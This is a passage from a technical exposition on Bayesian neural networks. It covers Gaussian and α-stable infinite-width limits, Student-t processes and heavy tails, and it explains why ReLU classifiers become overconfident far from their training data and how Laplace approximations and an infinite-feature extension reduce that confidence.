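The output weights are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. At a single input, $f_n(x)$ is a sum of $n$ independent terms with the same distribution and a variance of $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}(h(x)^2)$, divided by $\sqrt n$. If this variance is finite, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian as $n$ grows. At several inputs, each unit contributes a vector of values, and the multivariate version of the theorem gives a joint Gaussian with covariance

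$$K(x, x') = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big(h(x)\,h(x')\big)$$

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and here its kernel is $K$. Radford Neal derived this limit in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), and later work extended it to deep networks.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the weight distribution, so Laplace weights, or Student-t weights with 5 degrees of freedom, lead to the same Gaussian process as Gaussian weights with the same variance. With these Student-t weights and $n$ hidden units that each output 1 or −1 according to the sign of their input, the kurtosis of the network's output is $3 + 6/n$, or 3.06 for 100 units. The output still has a power-law tail at any finite width, but that tail holds little probability. A very large output almost always comes from one very large weight, and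 at a width of 100 such outputs are about a thousandth as probable as with a single unit.

### Independent weights with infinite variance

The central limit theorem fails if the weights have infinite variance. The limit is then a stable distribution, which Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, define by its characteristic function. In the symmetric case with scale $\sigma$, this is

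$$\mathbb{E}(e^{itX}) = e^{-\sigma^\alpha|t|^\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 2$$

An index $\alpha$ of 2 gives a Gaussian, and an index of 1 gives the Cauchy distribution, which is a Student-t with one degree of freedom. For any index below 2, the probability of exceeding $x$ falls like $x^{-\alpha}$, so the variance is infinite.

Suppose the output weights are independent and stable, and divide their sum by $n^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $\sqrt n$. Characteristic functions of independent terms multiply, so once the hidden units are fixed,

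$$\mathbb{E}\big(e^{itf_n(x)} \mid h\big) = \prod_{j=1}^n e^{-\sigma^\alpha|t|^\alpha|h_j(x)|^\alpha/n} = \exp\Big(-\sigma^\alpha|t|^\alpha\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n|h_j(x)|^\alpha\Big)$$

By the law of large numbers, the average on the right tends to $\mathbb{E}(|h(x)|^\alpha)$ if this expectation is finite. The output is therefore stable in the limit, with the same index as the weights. The same argument applied to weighted sums of outputs at several inputs shows that the whole function is an α-stable process.

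With Cauchy weights, the sum over $n$ hidden units must be divided by $n$ to keep its spread the same at every width. An average of $n$ independent Cauchy variables with the same distribution also has that distribution, so if the hidden units output ±1 and the weights have scale 1, the network's output is exactly standard Cauchy at every width. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ instead would make the output of a 1,000-unit network about 32 times too spread out.

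With Cauchy weights, a few hidden units also dominate the output. The size of a sign unit's contribution is $|v_j|/\sqrt n$ for Gaussian weights and $|v_j|/n$ for Cauchy weights. The table gives the median size of the largest contribution, for comparison with the output's median size of 0.67 for Gaussian weights and 1 for Cauchy weights.

| Hidden units | Largest contribution, Gaussian weights | Largest contribution, Cauchy weights |
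|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.92 |

Neal found heavy-tailed priors attractive partly because a unit that keeps a large weight can represent a feature of the data, whereas in the Gaussian limit every unit becomes negligible. The sampled functions also differ from those in the Gaussian limit, because a sign unit switches at one boundary in the input space and a dominant one produces a large jump there. *Wide Stable Neural Networks* (Soto, 2024) reports that sampled functions have jump-like features with high probability even when the activation function is smooth and bounded.

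Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *α-Stable Convergence of Heavy-Tailed Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, proved that the limit also holds for weights that are not exactly stable, if their distribution is symmetric and its tails fall like a power law with an exponent below 2. For Student-t weights, the exponent is the number of degrees of freedom.

| Independent prior on each output weight | Divisor, up to a constant | Limit |
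|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, Laplace, or Student-t with more than 2 degrees of freedom | $n^{1/2}$ | Gaussian process |
| Student-t with 2 degrees of freedom | $(n\log n)^{1/2}$ | Gaussian process |
| Student-t with 1.5 degrees of freedom | $n^{2/3}$ | Stable process, α = 1.5 |
| Cauchy | $n$ | Stable process, α = 1 |

### Stable weights in deep networks

Favaro and colleagues extended the stable limit to networks of any depth, with all the hidden layers growing at once. If the weights and biases have scales $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$, the scale of the values in layer $l$ follows from the layer before:

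$$\sigma(l)^\alpha = \sigma_b^\alpha + \sigma_w^\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big(|\phi(f)|^\alpha\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function and $f$ is a stable variable with scale $\sigma(l-1)$. Extra layers change the scale but not the index, so the power law has the same exponent at every depth.

The expectation has to be finite, which rules out ReLU (the activation that sets negative inputs to zero) because a stable variable has no finite moment of order $\alpha$. Soto notes that ReLU networks may need a different divisor, if they have a stable limit at all.

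Jung and colleagues let the index differ between layers. For bounded activations, the limit at each layer has the index of the weights leading into that layer, regardless of the indices in earlier layers. A wide network with Gaussian weights in the last layer and Cauchy weights in all the others therefore has Gaussian outputs at any given input.

### Gaussian weights in finite networks

Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019) seem to contradict the Gaussian limit. In *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, they proved that with independent Gaussian weights and activations such as ReLU, the tails of the units become heavier with depth. The probability that a unit in layer $l$ exceeds $x$ falls roughly like

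$$\exp\big(-x^{2/l}\big)$$

up to constants. The first layer has Gaussian tails, the second has exponential tails like those of a Laplace distribution, and from the third layer on the tails are heavy in the strict sense.

The exponent $2/l$ comes from multiplying Gaussian weights. In a chain of single units without activation functions, the value at layer $l$ is the input times $l$ independent Gaussian weights. The most probable way for the product of the weights to reach a large value $x$ is for each weight to have a size of about $x^{1/l}$. The joint density of $l$ weights of that size is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{l}{2}x^{2/l})$.

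The two results take limits in different orders. The Gaussian limit holds the output value fixed while the width grows, and the result on depth holds the width fixed while the output value grows. In a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian output weights of variance 1, the output is exactly Gaussian once the hidden units are fixed, with variance

$$S = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n h_j(x)^2$$

In a wide network, $S$ is nearly constant, so ordinary outputs look Gaussian, but an unusually large $S$ can produce an extreme output. The table shows the probabilities when the hidden units are standard Gaussian, as they are without an activation function, so the output has a standard deviation of 1 at every width.

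| Hidden units | Probability beyond 4 standard deviations | Probability beyond 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0006 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Infinitely many | 0.00006 | 2 × 10⁻²³ |

A wide, shallow network with Gaussian weights has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but the difference is almost negligible in practice. With 100 units, outputs beyond 4 standard deviations are only 1.6 times as probable as under a Gaussian. Outputs beyond 10 standard deviations are about 180,000 times as probable, but they are still too rare to matter.

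Large-deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, locates the change. It takes place at outputs of about $\sqrt n$ standard deviations. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, study networks at this scale. For one input and one hidden layer, the probability of an output near $y\sqrt n$ is roughly $e^{-nI(y)}$, with

$$I(y) = \min_{\kappa}\Big(\frac{y^2}{2\kappa} + J(\kappa)\Big)$$

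where $J(\kappa)$ is the cost of $S$ taking the value $\kappa$. At the typical value the cost is zero, and the expression is that of a Gaussian. The minimum can only be lower, so at this scale the tails are at least as heavy as Gaussian ones. The researchers drew 10 million random ReLU networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256, and the observed rate of decay approached the predicted one as the width grew.

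The outputs of a ReLU network are nearly Gaussian only if the network is much wider than it is deep. According to the kurtosis formula of Noci and colleagues, a network with 1,000 units per hidden layer has nearly Gaussian output with two layers of weights, but a kurtosis of 4.9 with 101 layers. With bounded activations such as tanh, $S$ cannot exceed 1, so the far tails stay Gaussian at any width.

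### One variance shared by all output weights

Heavy tails can survive infinite width without infinite variance if the weights are dependent. Let $v_j = \sqrt V\,\varepsilon_j$, where the $\varepsilon_j$ are independent standard Gaussians and $V$ is a single random variance for the whole output layer, with an inverse-gamma distribution. Then

$$f_n(x) = \sqrt V\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n \varepsilon_j\,h_j(x)$$

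For a given $V$, the sum still tends to a Gaussian process, with kernel $VK$ for some kernel $K$, but adding more units does not average out $V$. Averaging over $V$, as in the earlier derivation with an unknown variance, makes the joint distribution of the outputs at any set of inputs a multivariate Student-t. This is the Student-t process, and Lee and colleagues showed that it arises in this way from infinitely wide networks of many architectures.

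Under the shared variance, each weight on its own has a Student-t distribution. With 5 degrees of freedom, this is the same distribution as in the earlier example, where independent weights gave a Gaussian limit, but here the outputs keep a power-law tail at infinite width.

Conditioning on data shows another difference. Let $y$ be a vector of $N$ observed outputs and $K$ the kernel matrix at their inputs, with any noise variance included on its diagonal and also multiplied by $V$. Given $V$, the density of $y$ is proportional to $V^{-N/2}e^{-\beta/2V}$, where $\beta = y^\top K^{-1}y$ measures how large the outputs are compared with what the kernel predicts. If $V$ has $\nu$ degrees of freedom and a prior mean of 1, its density is proportional to $V^{-\nu/2-1}e^{-(\nu-2)/2V}$. Multiplying the two gives another inverse-gamma density, whose mean is the fraction below. The predictive variance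 at a new input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x) \mid y\big) = \frac{\nu - 2 + \beta}{\nu - 2 + N}\;\tilde k(x)$$

where $\tilde k(x)$ is the predictive variance of the Gaussian process with kernel $K$, a formula that Shah and colleagues derived for Student-t processes. The Gaussian process's variance depends on where the observations lie but not on their values. In the Student-t process, the values enter through $\beta$, which averages $N$ if the Gaussian process is right.

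For example, take 10 observations, 5 degrees of freedom, and two new inputs at which $\tilde k$ is 0.1 and 1.

| Observed β | Factor | Variance at the nearer input | Variance at the farther input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.038 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 3.31 | 0.33 | 3.31 |

Surprising observations widen the predictions by the same factor everywhere, including in regions far from those observations. The practical advantage over a Gaussian process is also smaller than the formula suggests, because users of Gaussian processes commonly estimate the kernel's overall scale from the data, which makes the predictive variance depend on the observed outputs too. The remaining advantage is accounting for uncertainty about that scale, which matters most when there are few observations.

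### One observation under three priors

A small example shows how differently these priors respond to data. Take an infinitely wide network of sign units and two inputs, chosen so that half the units have the same sign at both inputs and half have opposite signs. Let $A$ be the total contribution to the first output from the units that agree, and $B$ the contribution from those that differ. The outputs are then

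$$f(x_1) = A + B, \qquad f(x_2) = A - B$$

Someone observes $f(x_1)$ without noise and wants to predict $f(x_2)$.

With independent Gaussian weights, $A$ and $B$ are independent Gaussians with equal variances, so their sum says nothing about their difference. With independent Cauchy weights, $A$ and $B$ are independent Cauchy variables with scale 1/2. If the observation is $y$, the density of $f(x_2)$ is proportional to

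$$\frac{1}{\big(1 + (f+y)^2\big)\big(1 + (f-y)^2\big)}$$

The third row uses a shared variance with 3 degrees of freedom and a prior mean of 1.

| Prior on the output weights | Prediction after observing 0 | Prediction after observing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 |
| Independent Cauchy | Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, standard deviation 1 | Two bumps, near −10 and 10, standard deviation 10.0 |
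| Shared random variance | Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom, standard deviation 0.7 | Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom, standard deviation 7.1 |

Under the Gaussian prior, the most probable way to get an output of 10 is for $A$ and $B$ both to be 5. Under the Cauchy prior, one of them is probably close to 10 and the other close to 0, because one extreme value is much more probable than two large ones. The prediction is therefore near 10 if the dominant units agree at the two inputs and near −10 if they differ. With the shared variance, the predictive distribution is one broad bell around zero, because the observation is only evidence that all the weights are large.

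Under the Cauchy prior, $f(x_2)$ has infinite variance before the observation and finite variance after it. After the observation, the tails of its density fall as the inverse fourth power of distance instead of the inverse square, because an extreme $f(x_2)$ requires both $A$ and $B$ to be extreme and their contributions to nearly cancel at $x_1$.

More training points do not make this tail fall with a higher power, whereas the Student-t process gains one degree of freedom with each point. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the new input falls between two neighbouring training inputs. The function changes between the left neighbour and the new input only through the units that switch sign there, and between the new input and the right neighbour through other units. The data determine the total change across the gap, so one part can be huge only if the other is huge in the opposite direction.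 The product of the two Cauchy densities therefore again falls with the fourth power. The amount of probability in the tail does depend on the gap. Few units switch sign very near a training input, and at the input itself Gaussian noise in the data leaves only a Gaussian tail. Independent Cauchy weights can thus make a prediction's tail more prominent away from the data, which Bayesian linear regression with a shared variance could not do.

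### Posteriors of wide networks

These calculations condition the limiting process on data, but a real network has finite width. As its width grows, its posterior approaches the limit's posterior under mild conditions. If $L$ is the likelihood of the data and $F$ is any bounded continuous quantity computed from the outputs, the posterior mean of $F$ is $\mathbb{E}(FL)/\mathbb{E}(L)$, with both expectations under the prior. When $L$ is also bounded and continuous, as with Gaussian noise, both expectations converge because the prior does. Soto proved a version for whole functions under stable weights. This version allows Cauchy weights for inputs of any dimension but excludes ReLU. As with the Gaussian limit, this kind of convergence covers ordinary probabilities but not the extreme tails.

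*Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) describes how data change the distribution of a network's outputs. In the paper's prior, all the weights leaving a hidden unit share a random variance, and each unit has its own. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs are a mixture of Gaussians with a random covariance matrix. Part of this matrix is an average over many units with negligible individual contributions, and the rest comes from individual units with large variances. The paper proves that, with Gaussian noise, the posterior at the training inputs is again a mixture of Gaussians. The posterior gives more weight to covariance matrices that explain the observed outputs and less to those that are larger than needed. With independent Gaussian weights, the covariance matrix is fixed, so this reweighting does not occur.

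Papagiannouli and colleagues report that data can nonetheless select a different kernel in infinitely wide networks with Gaussian weights. Their result depends on an unusual likelihood, which they sharpen in proportion to the width $n$ and apply to outputs divided by $\sqrt n$. For a single observation $y$, the exponent of the likelihood is

$$-\frac n2\Big(\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt n} - y\Big)^2 = -\frac12\big(f(x) - \sqrt n\,y\big)^2$$

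This is ordinary Gaussian noise around a target of $\sqrt n\,y$, so as $n$ grows, the observations move into the region where the tails of the network's output distribution stop being Gaussian. With fixed targets and fixed noise, the kernel would stay the same in the limit.

They compared the two scalings on a network of 128 ReLU units fitted to six points from a step function. At an input outside the training range, the predictions had a mean of 1.94 and a standard deviation of 0.19 under the sharpened likelihood, and a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 1.98 under the usual one. Most of the difference in standard deviation comes from the change of units, since 1.98 divided by $\sqrt{128}$ is 0.17. The experiment is therefore not evidence that sharper predictions are better calibrated.

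### Computing the posterior under infinite-variance weights

For a long time nobody had a practical way to compute predictions from the stable limit, because it has no covariance function and its density usually has no closed form. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (Loría and Bhadra, 2023) provides a method for networks with one hidden layer of sign units. It represents each stable variable as a Gaussian with a random variance. For example, a Cauchy variable is a Gaussian whose standard deviation is $1/|g|$, where $g$ is another standard Gaussian. Given these variances, the network is a Gaussian process, and the standard formulas give its predictions. A sampler proposes new variances, accepts or rejects them based on how well they fit the data, and averages the resulting Gaussian predictions.

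On functions with jumps, the stable method had a lower mean absolute error than two Gaussian-process methods and a 100-unit Bayesian network with Gaussian weights. One such function alternates between 0 and 5 with three jumps, and was observed at 40 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The Gaussian processes smoothed over the jumps, and the stable method's 90 percent intervals were generally narrower than those of the Bayesian Gaussian process. On a smooth function, cross-validation chose an index of 1.9, close to Gaussian, and the methods had similar errors. On house prices in Taipei, with 138 test cases, the stable method had an error of 0.415 and the Bayesian Gaussian process 0.402, which is no real difference given standard errors of 0.07 and 0.05.

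The method's computation grows as $n^{I+2}$ for $n$ training points with $I$ input features, so it is feasible for only one or two features. A follow-up, *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (Loría and Bhadra, 2024), removed this restriction and allowed more layers, but with a different prior. In the first layer, each input feature has its own random variance, and in each later layer, all the weights share one. The weights still have infinite variance, but they are no longer independent, and the divisor is $\sqrt n$. The prior resembles the one behind the Student-t process, but it also allows the model to learn which features matter.

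The table compares this method with a Bayesian Gaussian process that learns its kernel's parameters and with the fixed-kernel limit of a network with Gaussian weights. Each cell gives the root mean squared error, then the coverage of the 90 percent intervals. The simulation used 300 training points from a function of ten features that jumps across six boundaries.

| Dataset | Shared infinite-variance scales | Bayesian Gaussian process | Fixed-kernel Gaussian limit |
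|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jumps | 8.08, 89.7% | 10.39, 65.2% | 8.92, 60.7% |
| Boston housing | 2.59, 91.9% | 2.58, 93.2% | 3.00, 68.5% |
| Energy | 0.46, 87.4% | 0.68, 97.0% | 2.18, 68.8% |
| Yacht | 0.31, 95.3% | 0.48, 95.0% | 3.88, 67.6% |

In the simulation, only the heavy-tailed prior had coverage close to 90 percent. None of the methods learned the function well, as their errors were large relative to the noise, which had a standard deviation of only 0.5. But the heavy-tailed prior gave intervals wide enough to account for its errors. Adding layers made no meaningful difference to the errors. The method with the heavy-tailed prior took about 2.7 hours, compared with 12 minutes for the Bayesian Gaussian process.

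The real datasets provide less evidence about heavy tails. The fixed-kernel limit covered far too few outcomes, but the Bayesian Gaussian process covered at least 93 percent on all three. The Gaussian process could adapt its kernel to the data, which probably explains more of the gap than the shape of the tails does. Whether heavy-tailed priors help finite networks on benchmarks is a separate question.

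## Why are classifiers overconfident far from their training data, and does uncertainty about the weights cure it?

A classifier built from ReLU units becomes almost certain of one class on nearly any input far enough from its training data. Accounting for uncertainty about the weights usually lowers this confidence, but not always to a level the evidence supports. Heavy tails can appear in the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, because the logits vary across the weight settings in the posterior. The predictive distribution of the class label has no tails because it is a list of probabilities, one for each class.

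### Why the confidence tends to 1

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the result for networks with a single weight setting. As long as no ReLU unit switches between outputting zero and passing on its input, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into regions, one for each pattern of on and off units that occurs, and a finite network has finitely many. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

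Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\delta$, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The ray cannot leave a convex region and return to it later, so it passes through finitely many regions and stays in the last one forever. In that region the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\delta x) = \delta\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

with constant $v_k$ and $a_k$. Let $k^*$ be the class whose logit has the largest slope $v_k^\top x$. Its probability is

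$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\delta (v_l - v_{k^*})^\top x + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

All the slope differences in the exponents are negative, so as $\delta$ grows the sum tends to 0 and the confidence tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. Two slopes can then be equal only along exceptional directions. The theorem also covers convolutional layers, residual layers and max pooling.

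The theorem can also apply when only part of the input grows. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, consider a patient's fixed brain scan together with a date that moves further into the future. The scan adds a constant to each first-layer unit, as a change in bias would, so the theorem applies to the date alone and the confidence still tends to 1.

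The proof does not cover smooth activation functions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the output of a network using one of these, GELU, diverged on both sides, even though GELU is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. According to Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, keeps the logits bounded. This prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, but confidence can still be high. For example, two classes with logits of 10 and 0 have probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.00005.

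Some classifiers are not overconfident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks give the classes nearly equal probabilities there, because each unit responds only to inputs near particular training examples and its output is close to zero far from them.

### Why temperature scaling does not help

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number $T$, which divides their slopes by $T$ but leaves the order of the slopes unchanged. For example, if the logits of three classes along some ray are $0.5\delta$, $0.2\delta$ and $-0.1\delta$, their slopes become $0.5/T$, $0.2/T$ and $-0.1/T$, and the first class still has the largest slope.

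| δ | Confidence | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.9999 | 0.989 |
| 60 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |

With a temperature of 2, the classifier reaches any given confidence at twice the distance. A very large $T$ would push overconfidence even farther out but would also make the classifier underconfident on familiar inputs.

Hein and colleagues measured how far from the training data real networks become nearly certain, by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that classifies handwritten digits, 8.1 for animals and vehicles, and 28.1 for house numbers.

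### Averaging over uncertain weights

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies binary classifiers whose weights have a Gaussian distribution, such as a Laplace approximation to the posterior. With two classes, a single logit $a$ is enough. The probability of the first class is $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and the predictive probability is the average of $\sigma(a)$ over the weights.

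That average has no exact formula, but the probit approximation comes close. It replaces $\sigma(a)$ with $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. If $a$ is Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the average of this replacement is exactly $\Phi\big(m/\sqrt{8/\pi + v}\big)$. Changing $\Phi$ back to $\sigma$ gives

$$p(y = 1 \mid x, D) \approx \sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

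For example, a logit with mean 4 gives a probability of 0.98 if its standard deviation is 0 and 0.81 if its standard deviation is 4. This approximation does not change the sign of $m$, so the classifier's decisions and accuracy stay the same.

In the last region along a ray, the mean of the logit grows in proportion to $\delta$. So does its standard deviation, because uncertainty about a slope matters more at a greater distance. The ratio of the two, $r = |m|/\sqrt v$, therefore tends to a constant, and the approximate confidence tends to $\sigma(r/\sqrt{\pi/8})$, or about $\sigma(1.6\,r)$. For a network with uncertainty only in its last layer, Kristiadi and colleagues proved the bound

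$$\text{far-away confidence} \le \sigma\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. With uncertainty in every layer, they treat the network as linear in its weights near their mean. The bound becomes

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{s_{\min}(J)\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

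Here $u$ is the slope of the logit with respect to the input in the last region, $J$ contains the derivatives of $u$ with respect to the weights, and $s_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value.

Both bounds are below 1, but they can be too close to 1 to be useful. For example, if $\mu$ has length 3 and the best-determined combination of weights has a standard deviation of 0.1, the last-layer bound is below 1 by only about $10^{-21}$. The theorem guarantees that the confidence has a limit below 1, but not that this limit is near one half.

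### What the prior variance changes

The limit depends on the variance $\sigma_0^2$ of the Gaussian prior over weights. In a Laplace approximation, the posterior variance along a direction in which the log likelihood has curvature $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{1 + \sigma_0^2\lambda}$$

Where the data determine the weights well, $\lambda$ is large and the variance is about $1/\lambda$ whatever the prior. The variance stays at $\sigma_0^2$ where the data provide no information about the weights, because $\lambda$ is zero there.

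The earlier example with two weights, where $x_2 = 0$ in all the training data, becomes a classifier if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is the logit. Suppose both weights have a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the data give $w_1$ a mean of about 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The table gives the limiting confidence under the approximate formula.

| Direction of the ray | Prior standard deviation 1 | Prior standard deviation 10 |
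|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A wider prior makes a large difference along (1, 1), where the prediction depends on both weights, but none along (1, 0), where the classifier extrapolates a trend it has learned well.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the confidence falls as the prior variance rises and approaches that of the MAP estimate as the variance goes to zero. But a wide prior also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so they chose the variance by balancing low log loss on familiar validation images against high uncertainty on images of random noise.

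The PhD thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) builds a posterior from the same distinction between weights that the data determine and those they do not. It assigns a variance of 1 to the directions that leave the predictions on the training data unchanged, and zero to the others. In the two-weight example, $w_1$ would be certain and $w_2$ would have a standard deviation of 1. The thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration and OOD detection for large models, but attributes the continued lack of wide use of Bayesian methods to the computation they require.

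### Experiments with the Laplace approximation

Kristiadi and colleagues tested two-class problems made from the pairs of classes hardest to tell apart. Their far-away inputs were noise images multiplied by 100. The table gives the average confidence in percent, and the ideal on noise is 50.

| Images | Familiar, ordinary | Familiar, last-layer Laplace | Noise, ordinary | Noise, temperature scaling | Noise, last-layer Laplace |
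|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| Animals and vehicles | 96.3 | 76.4 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 50.6 |
| House numbers | 99.4 | 80.7 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 51.2 |
| 100 kinds of object | 94.5 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

The Laplace approximation brought the confidence on noise close to one half in three of the four cases, but it lowered the confidence on familiar images by 19 to 28 percentage points. A network that separates two handwritten digits normally gets far more than 79 percent of them right, so this one was probably quite underconfident on familiar images. The test also used the same kind of noise as the tuning, only brighter, so it was easier than a test with an unexpected kind of input.

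The theorem does not apply to more than two classes. The experiments multiplied the noise by 2,000 and also included two Laplace approximations over all layers. One ignores correlations between the weights, and the other, the Kronecker-factored version, keeps some of them.

| Images | Ideal | Ordinary | Last layer | All layers, no correlations | All layers, Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
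| Handwritten digits | 10 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
| Animals and vehicles | 10 | 98.7 | 17.4 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| House numbers | 10 | 98.7 | 27.5 | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| 100 kinds of object | 1 | 99.5 | 5.9 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

With a last-layer Laplace approximation, the digit classifier was 99.9 percent confident on far-away noise, and a random noise image had less than a 10 percent chance of getting lower confidence than a random digit. This is a clear exception to Kristiadi and colleagues' conclusion that all the Bayesian methods performed well on such noise. On the other datasets, the last-layer method worked best. It took 1.7 seconds to make predictions for the test set of animals and vehicles, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the Kronecker-factored version.

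### Removing the remaining confidence

The confidence levels off because the mean and the standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate. If the standard deviation grew faster, $r$ would fall to zero. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds infinitely many ReLU units to make the standard deviation grow faster.

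Imagine units at every position $c > 0$ on a line, where the unit at $c$ outputs $x - c$ for inputs beyond $c$ and zero before it. The units' output weights are independent Gaussians centred on zero, with a total variance of $s^2$ per unit of length. At input $x$, the variance of their sum is

$$s^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{s^2x^3}{3}$$

In a finite network, no more units switch on beyond some distance, and the variance then grows with the square of the distance. Here new units keep switching on, so the variance grows with the cube. The mean grows like $\delta$ and the standard deviation like $\delta^{3/2}$, so $r$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt\delta$. With $C$ classes, every class probability tends to $1/C$ under the paper's approximations.

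The method adds this extra variance to the logits of a trained Bayesian network. The variance is negligible near the origin, so if the data are centred there, predictions for familiar inputs hardly change. The cubic growth is an assumption in the prior over functions, and the data do not confirm it. Any variance that grew faster than the square of the distance would give the same limit.

In experiments, the extension lowered confidence far from the training data to the uniform level. The largest correction was again for handwritten digits, where the last-layer Laplace approximation had left confidence far above 10 percent. To improve results on less extreme inputs, Kristiadi and colleagues also applied the extension to the values in the network's hidden layers. The table shows the percentage of OOD images that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of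 familiar images.

| Trained on | Ordinary | Deep ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | With extension | With extension, tuned on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 28.2 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Animals and vehicles | 38.9 | 51.0 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 24.2 |
| House numbers | 17.8 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| 100 kinds of object | 72.2 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 65.8 | 63.0 |

The extension greatly improved OOD detection for digits but made little difference for photographs of animals and vehicles unless the tuning included noise images. Including them slightly worsened the ECE on familiar images. The guarantee at infinity therefore did not fully hold for ordinary OOD images.

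### Do heavy-tailed logits help?

Both papers assume Gaussian weights. The following calculation goes beyond them and allows other distributions. Far out, write the logit as $\delta(m + s\,\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random variable centred on zero that represents the uncertainty about the weights, and $r = m/s$ is positive. As $\delta$ grows, $\sigma$ of the logit tends to 1 when the bracket is positive and to 0 when it is negative. Its average therefore tends to the probability that the logit is positive:

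$$p(y = 1 \mid \delta x, D) \to P(\varepsilon > -r)$$

For a Gaussian this is $\Phi(r)$. The table compares the Gaussian with a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, once with the same scale and once with the same variance.

| r | Gaussian | Student-t, equal scale | Student-t, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.971 | 0.993 |
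| 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.992 | 0.998 |

At equal scale, heavy tails always lower the confidence, partly because the Student-t is also wider than the Gaussian. At equal variance, they lower it only when $r$ is above about 2.1. Below that, the Student-t gives higher confidence than the Gaussian because more of its probability is near its centre, which is above zero. So a heavy-tailed distribution of logits makes near-certain predictions less confident, but can make moderately confident ones more confident.

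Replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t can have little effect on a decision. In the earlier medical example, the system acted on its diagnosis when its confidence was above 99 percent. This requires $r$ to be above 2.33 for the Gaussian, 2.62 for a Student-t with the same variance, and 4.54 for a Student-t with the same scale. When $r$ is zero, any symmetric distribution gives a confidence of one half, whatever its tails. Lowering $r$ far from the data, as the infinite-feature extension does, is therefore a more dependable remedy than changing the shape of the distribution.

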